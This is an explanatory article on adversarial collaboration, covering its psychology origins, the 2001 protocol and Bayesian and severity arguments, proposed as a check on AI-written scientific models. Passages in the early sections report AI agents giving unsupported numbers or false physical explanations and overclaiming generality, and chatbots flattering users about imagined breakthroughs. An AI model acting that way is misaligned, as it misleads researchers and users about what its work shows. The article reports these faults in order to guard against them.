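# Adversarial collaboration as a check on AI-generated scientific models

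## What is adversarial collaboration, and why apply it to models written by AI?

Adversarial collaboration is joint research by people who disagree. Before anyone sees the results, the two sides choose a study, a measure and a decision rule that both accept as fair (the agreed test). Each side also records its prediction in advance, and nobody can alter it later (a locked prediction). The two sides publish the outcome together, whichever side it favours. Often an arbiter, a third party whom both sides trust, settles disputes over the design and keeps the record. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania also expects each side to describe the other's position in terms the other finds fair.

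Psychologists developed adversarial collaboration for disputes among themselves. It could also be used to check models written by AI, because AI systems write explanatory equations, programs and theories much faster than scientists can test them.

### Origins in psychology

In a typical published scientific dispute, one researcher critiques another's paper, the target replies, and the critic answers with a rejoinder. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, called this "angry science". In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he complained that critics tend to caricature the opposing view, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and then declare the whole position destroyed. Hardly anyone concedes a point in reply. Some researchers still prefer this approach. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, a post on the blog Unsafe Science,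 Lee strongly disagreed with Kahneman and argued that researchers who want to correct the record should just do so. A clear advantage of a published critique is that it doesn't need the target's consent.

In 1988, Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke published what was apparently the first adversarial collaboration in psychology. Latham and Erez had obtained conflicting results on whether people commit more strongly to a goal they helped to set. According to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the two reviewed each other's studies with Locke as mediator, listed every difference in procedure that might explain the conflict, and designed four experiments. The published papers had left out some of these differences. For instance, Latham's experimenters gave their instructions in a friendly and supportive way, while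 Erez's simply told people what score to reach.

Kahneman came to the idea separately. He had argued that people regret their actions more than their failures to act, whereas Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had found that older people dwell on what they did not do. Kahneman suspected that those late regrets were wistful and not very painful. The three ran studies together, and *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) reported a partial resolution. Kahneman then drew up a protocol and gave the practice its name, unaware of the 1988 project.

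Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman first published the protocol in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Their dispute concerned a description of a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked one group of students how many women like Linda were bank tellers, and another group how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave a higher average estimate, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by resemblance to a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" is ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the people who belong to both. If the students read the phrase that way, they had made no mistake.

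Kahneman and Tversky's conclusion therefore rested on an extra claim about how students read a three-letter word. Philosophers call such a claim an auxiliary assumption, meaning one that lies outside the core of a theory but is needed to derive the prediction. Auxiliary assumptions make theories hard to refute, since a theorist who dislikes a result can often blame one of them. Kahneman admitted in his lecture that he had done this. He called the repair an "extra wrinkle" that was hard to think of before the experiment but easy to find afterwards.

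Barbara Mellers served as arbiter in the Linda dispute, and she and the two adversaries presented their procedure as a new method. Locke wrote to tell them that it was not new. Four months later, in an *Erratum* (2001), they conceded that the method, "though good, is not new", and apologised to Latham, Erez and Locke. Kahneman (2003), in *Experiences of Collaborative Research*, argued for the method to a wider audience of psychologists. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) recounts that he hoped journal editors would require critics and their targets to attempt a constructive exchange, and that the practice would become standard. It has not become standard. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, list seventeen such publications between 1988 and 2024, though they expect their search missed some.

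### What AI systems now write

A scientific model is an equation, a program or a stated theory that explains observations or predicts new ones. Kepler's laws, for example, summarize centuries of astronomical records in a few statements about how planets move. An AI-generated scientific model is one written wholly or mostly by an AI system.

Fitted equations have the longest history. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) describes the task as a search for equations that balance predictive accuracy and simplicity. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose about ten candidate terms for an equation, and ordinary regression then assigns each term a weight. The system deletes each term in turn, measures how much the error rises on separate validation data, keeps the six most useful terms and asks the language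 model for more. The system found a new relationship in genomic data between DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, and pauses in the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, which a laboratory experiment later supported.

Other systems write models as programs. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves code by repeated variation and selection, to write short Python functions that predict how players behave in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. They treated the functions as hypotheses about the players' reasoning, and studied the simplest ones that fitted well rather than the best-fitting ones.

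Kosmos, an AI scientist, works through datasets and literature with little supervision and produces statistical analyses. In *Kosmos* (2025), its developers had experts mark a sample of its statements as supported or refuted. An independent evaluation, *When AI Does Science* (2025), tested three of Kosmos's radiation biology hypotheses against chance. One hypothesis was that a set of twelve genes predicts how patients fare. The evaluators compared that set with thousands of random sets of twelve genes, because a random set may also predict quite well.

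Finally, AI can write theories in prose. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) built a system that read 13,744 papers, mostly on AI and language processing, and wrote 2,856 theories. Each theory contains one or more laws, the conditions under which each law should hold, and the evidence for it.

### How to judge a model

A pendulum is enough to show the terms that scientists use here. Suppose a student times one at ten evenly spaced lengths, from 10 centimetres to one metre. The textbook law is

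T = 2π√(L/g)

where T is the time of one full swing, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The law passes close to all ten timings. That closeness is data fit: how well a model reproduces the observations it was built on.

A polynomial with ten adjustable constants fits better still, because it can pass through every point exactly. But it then reproduces the student's stopwatch errors along with the physics, which is called overfitting. Suppose the student next hangs a two-metre pendulum. The textbook law predicts a period of 2.84 seconds, but the polynomial's prediction can be wrong by more than a day if the original timings were off by about a hundredth of a second.

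The two-metre timing is held-out data, meaning observations used only to score the models, not to build them. The choice of held-out data matters because at 55 centimetres, in the middle of the original range, the two models would give nearly the same answer and the polynomial would look fine. Anyone who distrusted the polynomial would ask for the longer pendulum.

Coherence, a different virtue, is the degree to which a model's claims agree with one another and with accepted theory while needing few separate assumptions. The textbook law is coherent because it follows from Newton's mechanics and uses the same g that appears in the law for a falling stone. The polynomial's ten constants are not connected to anything else. But a coherent model can still make wrong predictions. When a pendulum swings 60 degrees to each side, its period is about 7 per cent longer than the textbook law predicts,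 because the derivation assumes small swings.

The student could preregister the prediction by writing "2.84 seconds, give or take 0.05" in a public, dated document, along with the method and the planned analysis, before hanging the longer pendulum. This would stop the student from adjusting the prediction later, but not from choosing an easy test. American Scientist likewise criticizes preregistration in general because it does not constrain how researchers choose their methods and does not involve an opponent.

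### Plausible models, scarce checking

Jansen and colleagues judged it infeasible to test thousands of theories by experiment, so they compared each law with papers published in the six months after the latest ones their system had read. They used a language model to decide whether each paper supported or contradicted the law. When they asked for accurate laws, about 90 per cent of the relevant evidence was supportive. When they asked for novel laws and had the language model generate them from memory alone, later papers were relevant to only 4 per cent of the laws, and just 34 per cent of that evidence was supportive. The language model's average estimate of the probability that its novel laws were true was 67 per cent. The 34 and 67 per cent figures cover different sets of laws, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of overconfidence. The 4 per cent figure is a bigger problem,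 because the laws that most needed testing were the ones that existing research could least often test.

Individuals working without a research team face the same difficulty. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a LessWrong post, describes people who come to believe, over a long conversation with a chatbot, that they have made a major discovery. They typically have no published research in the field. Their write-ups often combine several disciplines and rely on words such as "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence", and the chatbot tells them the work is important. eggsyntax advises them to show the work to a different model in a fresh account, without revealing whose it is, and to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. The next steps are to state a quantitative hypothesis, preregister its predictions and run the experiment.

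Commenters objected that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis or an experiment. eggsyntax largely agreed, but kept the rule because people who had been fooled would be the first to exempt themselves. The post acknowledges a more serious weakness in the advice, which is that people who believe in an idea design their own tests of it and may design ones it could not fail.

The post gave no figures for how often such work fails, but some were available for professional systems by late 2026. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge compared each paper with the agent's own files and passed 21 of the 135 for integrity. That rate depends on the judge, since a second one passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. When people traced a sample of the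 numbers by hand, they found that about four in five of the unsupported ones did appear in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for such a number would therefore not reveal the error.

Reading a paper closely is also a weak safeguard. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7 per cent of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Access to the working files raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent.

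Even accurate numbers can come with a false explanation. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to find a way of telling muons from electrons by the arrival times of light at a simulated detector. In 7 of 28 runs, an agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with faulty physics or claimed more generality than it had tested. Three agents measured how much of the light arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event. Electrons scored higher, which the agents attributed to a sharper initial flash. But in their own data, muons delivered 37 per cent of their light in the first nanosecond, and electrons only 17 per cent. The agents' measure separated the particles well at 10 metres but not at all at 25. The sample is small and the main model, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer current, but the case shows how a sceptical opponent could help by asking to see the result at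 25 metres.

Formal verification can certify that a mathematical proof is correct. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), researchers gave AI systems 68 open problems, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, with every solution formally verified. No comparable procedure can certify that an equation describes a cell or an economy, so somebody has to choose an observation that could prove the equation wrong.

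Adversarial collaboration could supply that choice in two ways. Human scientists can act as the rivals, with one group defending the AI system's model, another defending a competing account, and both agreeing on the test, much as Latham and Erez did. This puts people with relevant knowledge and a stake in the result on each side, but it is slow, and most of the participants whom Isch and colleagues surveyed found such projects harder than ordinary research. Alternatively, AI agents with opposed theories or objectives can act as the rivals within one test, and they could work as fast as other AI systems produce models. Given the student's ten timings, an agent built to maximise coherence would defend the textbook law and an agent built to maximise data fit would defend the polynomial, but they would still have to agree on which pendulum to hang next.

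## How does the protocol work, step by step?

In 2001, Mellers and colleagues published an eight-point protocol that rivals can follow when they need to agree on a test. They wrote that its suggestions would have made their own project, the Linda study, go better, so that study did not follow all of them.

### Stating the disagreement

Before designing anything, the two sides need to reduce their published arguments to one question that both agree is the point in dispute. The 2001 list doesn't include this as a separate step, but the authors still had to do it.

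Their dispute was over the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. If B means that Linda is a bank teller and F that she is a feminist, probability theory requires that

P(B and F) ≤ P(B)

Suppose that, of 100 women like Linda, 5 are bank tellers, 60 are feminists and 4 are both. The correct number of "bank tellers and active feminists" is 4. But someone who reads "and" as in "friends and colleagues" will count every woman who is a bank teller, a feminist or both, which gives 5 + 60 − 4 = 61.

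Hertwig already had some evidence for this reading. He had asked three groups of 30 students in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who saw the "and" version, 30 per cent asked the experimenter which meaning to use.

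Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous, but he did not believe the students in his own study had misread it. He also thought "who are" gave the answer away, because it strongly prompts people to think of a subset of bank tellers. The narrower question that remained was whether students would still make the error with a phrase that was clear but did not give the answer away.

If the sides skip this step, they may test a caricature. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) proposes a stricter safeguard. The critic writes the strongest version of the rival theory in their own words and practises defending it, while the theory's advocate checks this version for accuracy. The critic develops objections only after that, and the advocate checks those for misunderstandings too.

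### Choosing an arbiter

The protocol recommends considering an arbiter when the theoretical differences are deep or when the two laboratories work in very different ways. The arbiter coordinates the project, rules on disagreements and collects the data. Without an arbiter, each adversary has one vote and can block the other over any detail. Kahneman had worked with friends on the regret studies, but he and Hertwig both wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other, so they needed Mellers as an arbiter.

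Much of an arbiter's work is informal. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they had paused heated meetings, moved the two sides into separate email threads and pushed busy people to meet deadlines. Opinions differ on how much power an arbiter needs. *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022) reports that Philip Tetlock, a partner in the University of Pennsylvania project, thinks the ideal is a powerful central authority who can press both parties to be reasonable. Cory Clark, who leads the project, said she had mostly been gentle and that this had worked so far.

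### Designing the study

The two sides now look for a study in which their theories predict different results. Hertwig suggested the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He expected it to eliminate the error, because he thought it made the "either" reading unlikely. Kahneman accepted the phrase as a fair test but expected the error to persist, because he thought students were judging by resemblance. Both men expected no error with "who are", so that phrase could not have tested one theory against the other.

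Each student read a description of Linda and another of James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda, or like James, belonged to a certain category. The categories for Linda were bank tellers, feminists and various combinations of the two, and those for James were Republicans, artists and their combinations. Each student also judged one unrelated filler category, "high school teachers" for Linda and "unemployed" for James.

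No student saw both "bank tellers" and a combined phrase. Psychologists call this a between-subjects design. It mattered because when Kahneman and Tversky had shown the same students both items, most obeyed the probability rule. Kahneman argued that seeing both together alerts people to the rule. Hertwig had also used a between-subjects design in Munich, so the adversaries shared this method from the start.

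Joint design mainly prevents researchers from choosing methods that protect their own theory. *Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers can cherry-pick operational definitions, the concrete measures that stand in for an abstract idea. A psychologist who wanted people to look rational could show both items together, and one who wanted them to look irrational could show the items separately. Kahneman thought theorists do this without fully realising it, because their intuition steers them towards experiments likely to support their view. An opponent will push for experiments that could count against it.

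Under the protocol, if the sides disagree about unpublished data, the first study should include a replication that both accept. Hertwig's Munich results were in an unpublished manuscript, and the first experiment retested both of his phrases.

To decide whether the error had occurred, the authors compared the average estimate for each combined phrase with the average for the less likely category, such as bank tellers. They counted a higher estimate for the phrase as an error if the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. This rule is a weak test of Hertwig's prediction that "and are" would produce no difference, because a study with too few participants will often miss a difference that exists. The paper does not explain how the authors chose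 their group sizes.

### Recording the predictions

Once the design is fixed, each side tells the arbiter what result it expects and how it would interpret the opposite result, including which findings would change its mind at least to some extent. Clark calls this second part the "conditions of falsifiability". In her projects, each side has to agree before the study that a particular result would lead it to modify its position at least slightly.

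These locked predictions make it harder for the losing side to claim afterwards that it had expected the result, or that the result is irrelevant to its theory. The published Linda paper only partly meets this standard. It reports the direction of each man's prediction for "and are" but not the size, and it does not say how either planned to interpret an unwelcome result. A significant excess would have supported Kahneman's prediction equally whether it was two women or twenty. The student's pendulum prediction of 2.84 seconds, give or take 0.05, was much easier to get wrong.

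The arbiter keeps the record because adversaries remember their commitments differently. Kahneman said that the protocol had to deal with arguments about exactly what he and Hertwig had predicted, which took a lot of note-taking. If either man had kept the only notes, the other would have had little reason to trust them. A dated entry in a public registry now preserves part of this record, but it contains only what people submit. An arbiter who attends the discussions can also write down why each side accepted a measure as fair. One participant in the survey by Isch and colleagues advised also recording "conditional beliefs", meaning what each person would conclude from each possible result.

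### Collecting the data

The arbiter collects and controls the data, as Mellers did for the Linda study. In that study's first experiment, an average of 108 Ohio State undergraduates per group answered the questions at home for course credit, as part of a longer questionnaire.

An adversary who runs the study can influence it without cheating, as Latham's friendly experimenters and Erez's curt ones did in the goal-setting dispute. An adversary who controls the data can also delay or withhold them. Arbiters may have preferences too. One arbiter who took part in the survey guarded against this by analysing the data and writing up the results before learning which condition was which.

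The protocol asks for deadlines because delay tends to cause quarrels.

### Allowing each side another experiment

The protocol's most unusual rule is that both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, which both sides plan together, with the arbiter settling any disagreements.

Kahneman's reason for the rule came from working with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They had discovered an effect in visual perception together but disagreed about the role of attention in it. Kahneman would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a plausible way within minutes to reconcile it with her view. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory. Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result gives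 people an extra 15 IQ points. Once theorists know the result, they can work backwards to the "extra wrinkle" that their theory needs.

The protocol was not expected to stop people from doing this, so it gives each side a chance to test its new explanation. A losing side that blames an auxiliary assumption must design an experiment in which the assumption makes a difference. Limiting each side to one experiment also stops the cycle that Kahneman and Treisman had fallen into.

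Hertwig used his turn to remove the filler items, which the authors suspected had affected the first set of estimates. Each group averaged 96 students, who were paid a dollar each. Kahneman then used his turn to add filler items. About 40 Berkeley students per group ranked the target category and five fillers from most to least common before estimating each one. He reasoned that comparing categories encourages people to judge by resemblance, while considering a phrase on its own encourages them to analyse the wording.

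This rule has drawbacks. If both sides have agreed that the first study cannot settle the matter, neither has to concede when it loses, which weakens each side's earlier promise to name a result that would change its mind. The order of the extra experiments also matters, but the protocol does not specify it. Kahneman designed his experiment after seeing the results of Hertwig's, and Hertwig had no further experiment to respond with.

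### Interpreting and publishing

All participants agree at the start to co-author one article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that everyone accepts. If the adversaries still disagree about what the results mean, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit set in advance. An author with more to say can add a footnote telling readers where to find the rest.

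Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed, and each wrote his own discussion. In his, Hertwig warned that between-subjects comparisons can lead to absurd inferences, although he had agreed to one and had used the same design in Munich. The warning may well be right, but it shows that someone who accepts a test as fair can still criticise that kind of test later.

The arbiter's control of the data matters most if one side wants to abandon the project. The arbiter may then publish with the remaining adversary, so a participant cannot suppress the result by withdrawing. The article must report what happened. The arbiter also has the casting vote on where to publish. The authors warn editors that demands for major revisions could create impossible problems, since a requested change may force the adversaries to renegotiate wording that took them weeks to agree on.

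### Later variants

The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania asks participants to commit to stating each other's positions fairly, designing a fair test that both sides agree could change their minds, and publishing the results jointly, whichever side wins. The 2001 list leaves out the first of these steps. The three commitments do not mention an arbiter or a second experiment, but the project's teams have used both. Clark acts as an intermediary, and one team began designing another study after its study of biased reasoning gave each side partial support.

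Some projects have a theory-neutral team of researchers, who support neither side, run the experiment. Kahneman described a group of large collaborations on consciousness in which neutral laboratories collect the data, and he had heard that some of the theorists found the loss of control disconcerting. Using a neutral team makes it harder to defend a result by saying that only certain people can obtain it. Kahneman had once used this defense himself, when a former student doubted a study reporting that people walked more slowly after being made to think about old age. He told her that she would fail to replicate it because she lacked the necessary skill, and later said that this had probably been an error of judgment.

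In a third variant, called a registered report, a journal reviews the methods and accepts the paper before the researchers collect any data. *Registered Reports*, from the Center for Open Science, lists more than 300 journals that have used the format, some only for a special issue. The journal can withdraw its acceptance if the researchers depart from their plan or do poor work, but not because of the results.

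The psychology journal Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science lists adversarial collaborations as one type of registered report. The authors first submit an introduction, a full description of the method and a results section with blanks for the numbers. If one analysis depends on the outcome of another, they write out each possible path. After acceptance, they register the plan, run the study and fill in the blanks. They may add unplanned analyses if they label them exploratory, but they may not change their hypotheses or the substance of the introduction. If they withdraw the paper, the journal publicly records the reason.

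AMPPS also requires checks that do not depend on which theory is right. The Linda study could have required a minimum gap between students' estimates of how likely Linda is to be a feminist and how likely she is to be a bank teller, because Kahneman's theory predicts an error only if the first estimate is much higher. The authors recognised the importance of this gap only after the first experiment.

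Registered reports and adversarial collaboration make up for each other's weaknesses. In a registered report, reviewers can ask for changes before the data exist, when neither side knows which changes would help it. This avoids the late revisions that the 2001 authors feared. Isch and colleagues add that joint projects tend to produce qualified findings, which journals might otherwise reject as unexciting. Adversaries are motivated to find faults in the design, while ordinary reviewers may not be. AMPPS's *Call for Papers* invites combinations of the two methods, especially replications that one side expects to succeed and the other expects to fail. AMPPS also lets authors propose further experiments after it accepts the first, which leaves room for the second-experiment rule.

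### What the written agreement must fix

Survey participants recommended a written agreement that serves "almost as a contract". The decision rule is probably the hardest part to write, because it often requires a number that can't be derived from theory. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* (2025), one side argued that students who support cancelling speakers mainly want to suppress conservative views, while the other thought they were mostly concerned about professional standards and social harm. The first side decided in advance that 20 per cent support for restrictions would be problematic. The paper acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could change it after the responses were collected.

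The agreement also needs a procedure for changing the plan. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), from one of the consciousness projects, requires the teams at both experimental sites and the leaders of all three theories to approve any amendment, which they then add to the public registration with the date and time.

The table draws mainly on the AMPPS rules and the 2001 protocol.

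| Item | What the agreement should state | What the Linda study did |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | The exact wording of every question, and which answers will decide the dispute | Asked how many of 100 people fitted a category; the predictions differed on "and are" |
| Exclusions | Who can take part, which responses to discard and when to stop collecting data | Recruited undergraduates; the paper gives no rule for discarding answers |
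| Analysis | Every processing step and statistical test, including any that depend on earlier results | Compared average estimates at the 5 per cent significance level |
| Decision rule | Which results favour each side, how large a difference must be, and which results favour neither | A significant excess for "and are" favoured Kahneman, and no significant excess favoured Hertwig; no minimum size |
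| Handling of surprises | Who must approve a change, where to record it and how many further experiments each side may propose | Allowed each side one further experiment |
| Authorship | Who signs, who writes each part, who controls the data and what happens if someone withdraws | All three signed; Kahneman and Hertwig wrote separate discussions |

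## What does agreeing on a test in advance guarantee?

With a written agreement of this kind, readers can be confident that neither side chose the test alone, that both predictions are on record, and that the result will be published whichever side it supports.

Even if both sides agree on a test in advance, the winning theory may still be false. The test may address only a minor claim of each theory, and the losing side can still explain the result away.

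### How far one result should move a reader

Suppose theory A gives some effect a probability of 0.8 and theory B gives it 0.3. A neutral reader starts out thinking the two theories equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under A divided by its probability under B. If the effect appears, the ratio is 0.8/0.3, so even odds become 8 to 3 and A's probability rises from 0.5 to 8/11, or 0.73. If the effect does not appear, the ratio is 0.2/0.7 and A's probability falls to 2/9, or 0.22.

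Neither result would come close to settling whether A or B is right. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, reproduce a conventional scale on which a ratio between 1 and 3 counts as "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate and 10 to 30 as strong. On this scale, the effect would be anecdotal evidence for A, and its absence would be moderate evidence for B. If three independent experiments all produced the effect, the ratio would be about 19 and the probability of A would be 0.95.

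Fixing the predictions in advance provides one mathematical guarantee, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo describes in *Severe Testing* (2025). If B is true, the probability of a result that favours A by a factor of c or more is at most 1/c. In the example, a result that favours A by 8 to 3 can occur at most 37.5 per cent of the time when B is true, and it actually occurs 30 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds only if one of the two theories is true, both give definite probabilities, and nobody changes those probabilities after seeing the data.

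Suppose the effect does not appear, and A's advocate replies that the participants were tired, which would have hidden it. With this extra assumption, the probability of "no effect" under A rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the same as under B. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so A's probability returns to 0.5, its value before the experiment.

If the advocate had raised the possibility beforehand, the agreement could have asked how likely it was. Say the answer was 0.2. A's overall probability of "no effect" would then have been

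0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

which leaves A at 0.30 after the result. The assumption still helps, since A would otherwise have fallen to 0.22. But it has a price, because A would have reached only 0.70 if the effect had appeared, instead of 0.73.

Someone who adds an assumption after seeing the result risks nothing, and has no reason to stop at one that gives "no effect" a probability of 0.7. An assumption that made "no effect" certain would raise the probability of A to 0.59, above that of the theory that had predicted the result. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis according to which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

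### Fifteen extra IQ points

The protocol's second-experiment rule came from Kahneman's experiments with Anne Treisman, which show how easily honest people come up with the free assumption. The two were studying apparent motion when, one February, they were invited to speak at a psychology conference in November. Kahneman suggested taking two consecutive slots. Treisman pointed out that they did not agree, and he answered that they had plenty of time to run experiments and find out who was right.

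They ran several experiments, but each of them explained away every unwelcome result. Kahneman later joked that getting one added 15 points to a person's IQ. They gave their two talks in November without resolving the disagreement, and neither had changed their mind when they published the experiments eight years later.

Kahneman's explanation is that people reason in different directions before and after a result. Beforehand, they reason forwards from their theory and cannot see how it could produce the result their opponent expects, so they provisionally concede that such a result would count against them. Once they have the result, they can reason backwards from it, which makes it much easier to find the missing assumption that would let their theory produce it. They think their only mistake was to accept the experiment as a fair test, so they don't feel that they are breaking a promise.

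An advocate acting in good faith therefore cannot account for the late assumption specifically. A's advocate had not yet thought of the tired participants when agreeing to 0.8. A cautious advocate could offer 0.7 to allow for explanations that nobody has thought of yet, but the 2001 protocol does not ask for this. Kahneman expected adversaries to go back on their commitments in good faith, and had seen something similar in himself. After other researchers discredited much of the work on behavioural priming, he publicly retracted the chapter he had based on it, then found that his view of how the mind works had not changed at all.

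### When it is reasonable to blame an assumption

A prediction sometimes fails because the participants were tired, even though the theory is correct. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a theory on its own, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point. A prediction follows from the theory's core together with its auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but logic alone cannot identify which.

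The Hungarian philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists usually keep the core of a theory and revise the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it. Negro (2024) explains his account of scientific progress in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*. Lakatos considered such revisions rational as long as they lead to new predictions and some of those come true. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions do this, and degenerating if they only repair old failures. He thought that scientists give up even a degenerating programme only when a better one can replace it, not because of a single experiment.

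By this standard, A's advocate should predict that the effect will appear in rested participants. The second-experiment rule allows that test. Suppose A's probability is 0.30 after the first study, and the effect is still 0.8 probable under A and 0.3 under the other theory. If the effect appears in the rested group, A's probability rises to 0.53. If the advocate never runs the second study, readers have no reason to give A more than 0.30.

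Lakatos also came to think that a prediction need not come before the result. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein did not build general relativity to explain the discrepancy, but the theory accounted for it, and Lakatos counted this as a success. In his later view, a fact can support a theory if it did not help to shape that theory. A result can therefore count without a locked prediction, but locking the prediction is the easiest way to prove that the result did not shape the theory.

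Negro also concludes that the more auxiliary assumptions a prediction needs, the less its failure should count against a theory's core. An example comes from one of the consciousness projects, which involves integrated information theory. This theory identifies consciousness with the structure of causes and effects inside a system such as the brain. Its supporters predicted that space would seem smaller around the eye's blind spot, where there is less visual cortex. To derive this, they had to assume that grid-like networks in the visual cortex underlie the experience of space, and that the missing connections there would change how space feels. According to the *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, they had only medium confidence in the prediction. They also predicted that judgments near the blind spot would vary more. That prediction came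 from signal detection theory, a general account of how people make uncertain judgments, so its failure would not count against integrated information theory.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from the same project, points out that every theory in a joint test must make a prediction. Theories that address different questions may have to borrow assumptions to make one, and the need to agree may lead researchers to compromise on an experiment about something peripheral to all of the theories.

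A loser who blames the assumptions may thus be acting reasonably, and the test may still be useful. Ceci, Clark, Jussim and Williams, following Lakatos, argue in American Scientist that a theory fails when the scientific community abandons it, even if its best-known defenders never admit defeat. On this view, readers with no stake in either theory need the locked predictions most.

### Has the winner passed a severe test?

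Even these readers may overrate the winner, because an agreed test compares only the theories included in it. Suppose the effect has a probability of 0.9 under a theory C, which neither side holds. A reader who thought all three theories equally likely before seeing the effect would afterwards put A at 0.40, B at 0.15 and C at 0.45. The result still favours A over B by 8 to 3, but C, which the test left out, is the most probable of the three.

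This is a practical problem in fields with many competing theories. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* counts more than two dozen theories of consciousness, while each joint project takes years and compares only a few.

Mayo uses the term "non-exhaustive contrastivism" for the fallacy of trusting the better of two theories when others are possible. In her example, a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, and so favours the claim that 90 per cent of swans are white by an infinite likelihood ratio. But it barely tests the 90 per cent figure, since the true figure might still be 30 per cent.

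Her alternative is the severe test, an idea she developed from the philosopher Karl Popper. Data support a claim only if they fit it and the method would probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. In the example, A would have failed 70 per cent of the time if B were true, but only 10 per cent of the time if C were true. A has therefore passed a moderately severe test against B, but has hardly been tested against C.

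The 1919 eclipse observations tested Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arc seconds against Newton's prediction of 0.87. Two expeditions measured 1.98 and 1.61, with margins of error that excluded Newton's figure. Mayo stresses that this comparison was only the beginning. Defenders of Newton proposed other causes for the bending, many of which fitted the measurements better than Einstein's prediction did, and scientists had to refute them one by one.

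Severity also limits how much the winner can claim, because data that are good evidence for an effect can be poor evidence for a large one. In another of Mayo's examples, an engineer takes 100 temperature measurements of the water leaving a plant and gets an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the true average exceeds 150 degrees passes with a severity of about 0.98. The severity falls to 0.84 for the claim that it exceeds 151, and to 0.16 for 153.

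Ceci and colleagues speculate that rivals make severe tests more likely, because each side badly wants to find the flaws in the other's theory. They call for later studies to check whether joint projects are more valid. In a November 2025 blog post, *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, Mayo welcomes the argument but warns that data can fit one theory much better than another even if nobody has done much to probe the better-fitting one.

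The speculation is plausible where the rivals disagree. B's advocate has a strong reason to look for a result that A cannot explain. But neither advocate has much reason to bring up C, which might explain the results better than either A or B, or to question an assumption that both theories share. An arbiter could ask before the study which other theories predict the same result. This would take little effort, but neither the 2001 protocol nor the Pennsylvania project's three commitments require it.

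### What happens when the plan changes

A test's severity, in Mayo's sense, depends on how often the method would give misleading results, and therefore on everything the researchers might have done with the data. Preregistration is supposed to make those possibilities visible. Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that it fails to do so whenever researchers are allowed to depart from their plan.

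Suppose there is no real effect. A researcher who runs k independent tests at the 5 per cent level and counts any success will see at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95^k

which is 14 per cent for three tests. Rubin applies this to changes that researchers make for good reasons. Suppose the plan calls for Student's t-test, which assumes that the measurements vary by about the same amount in both groups. If they turn out not to, a careful researcher will switch to Welch's t-test, which does not need that assumption. With different data, some other sensible change might have been necessary. Nobody can list all the possible changes in advance, so k is unknown, and nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure would mislead. Refusing to change the plan doesn't help either, because the planned test would then be invalid for some sets of data.

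Using surveys from five fields, Rubin estimates that about three-quarters of preregistered studies depart from their plans at least once. In psychology, the figures range from 59 to 93 per cent.

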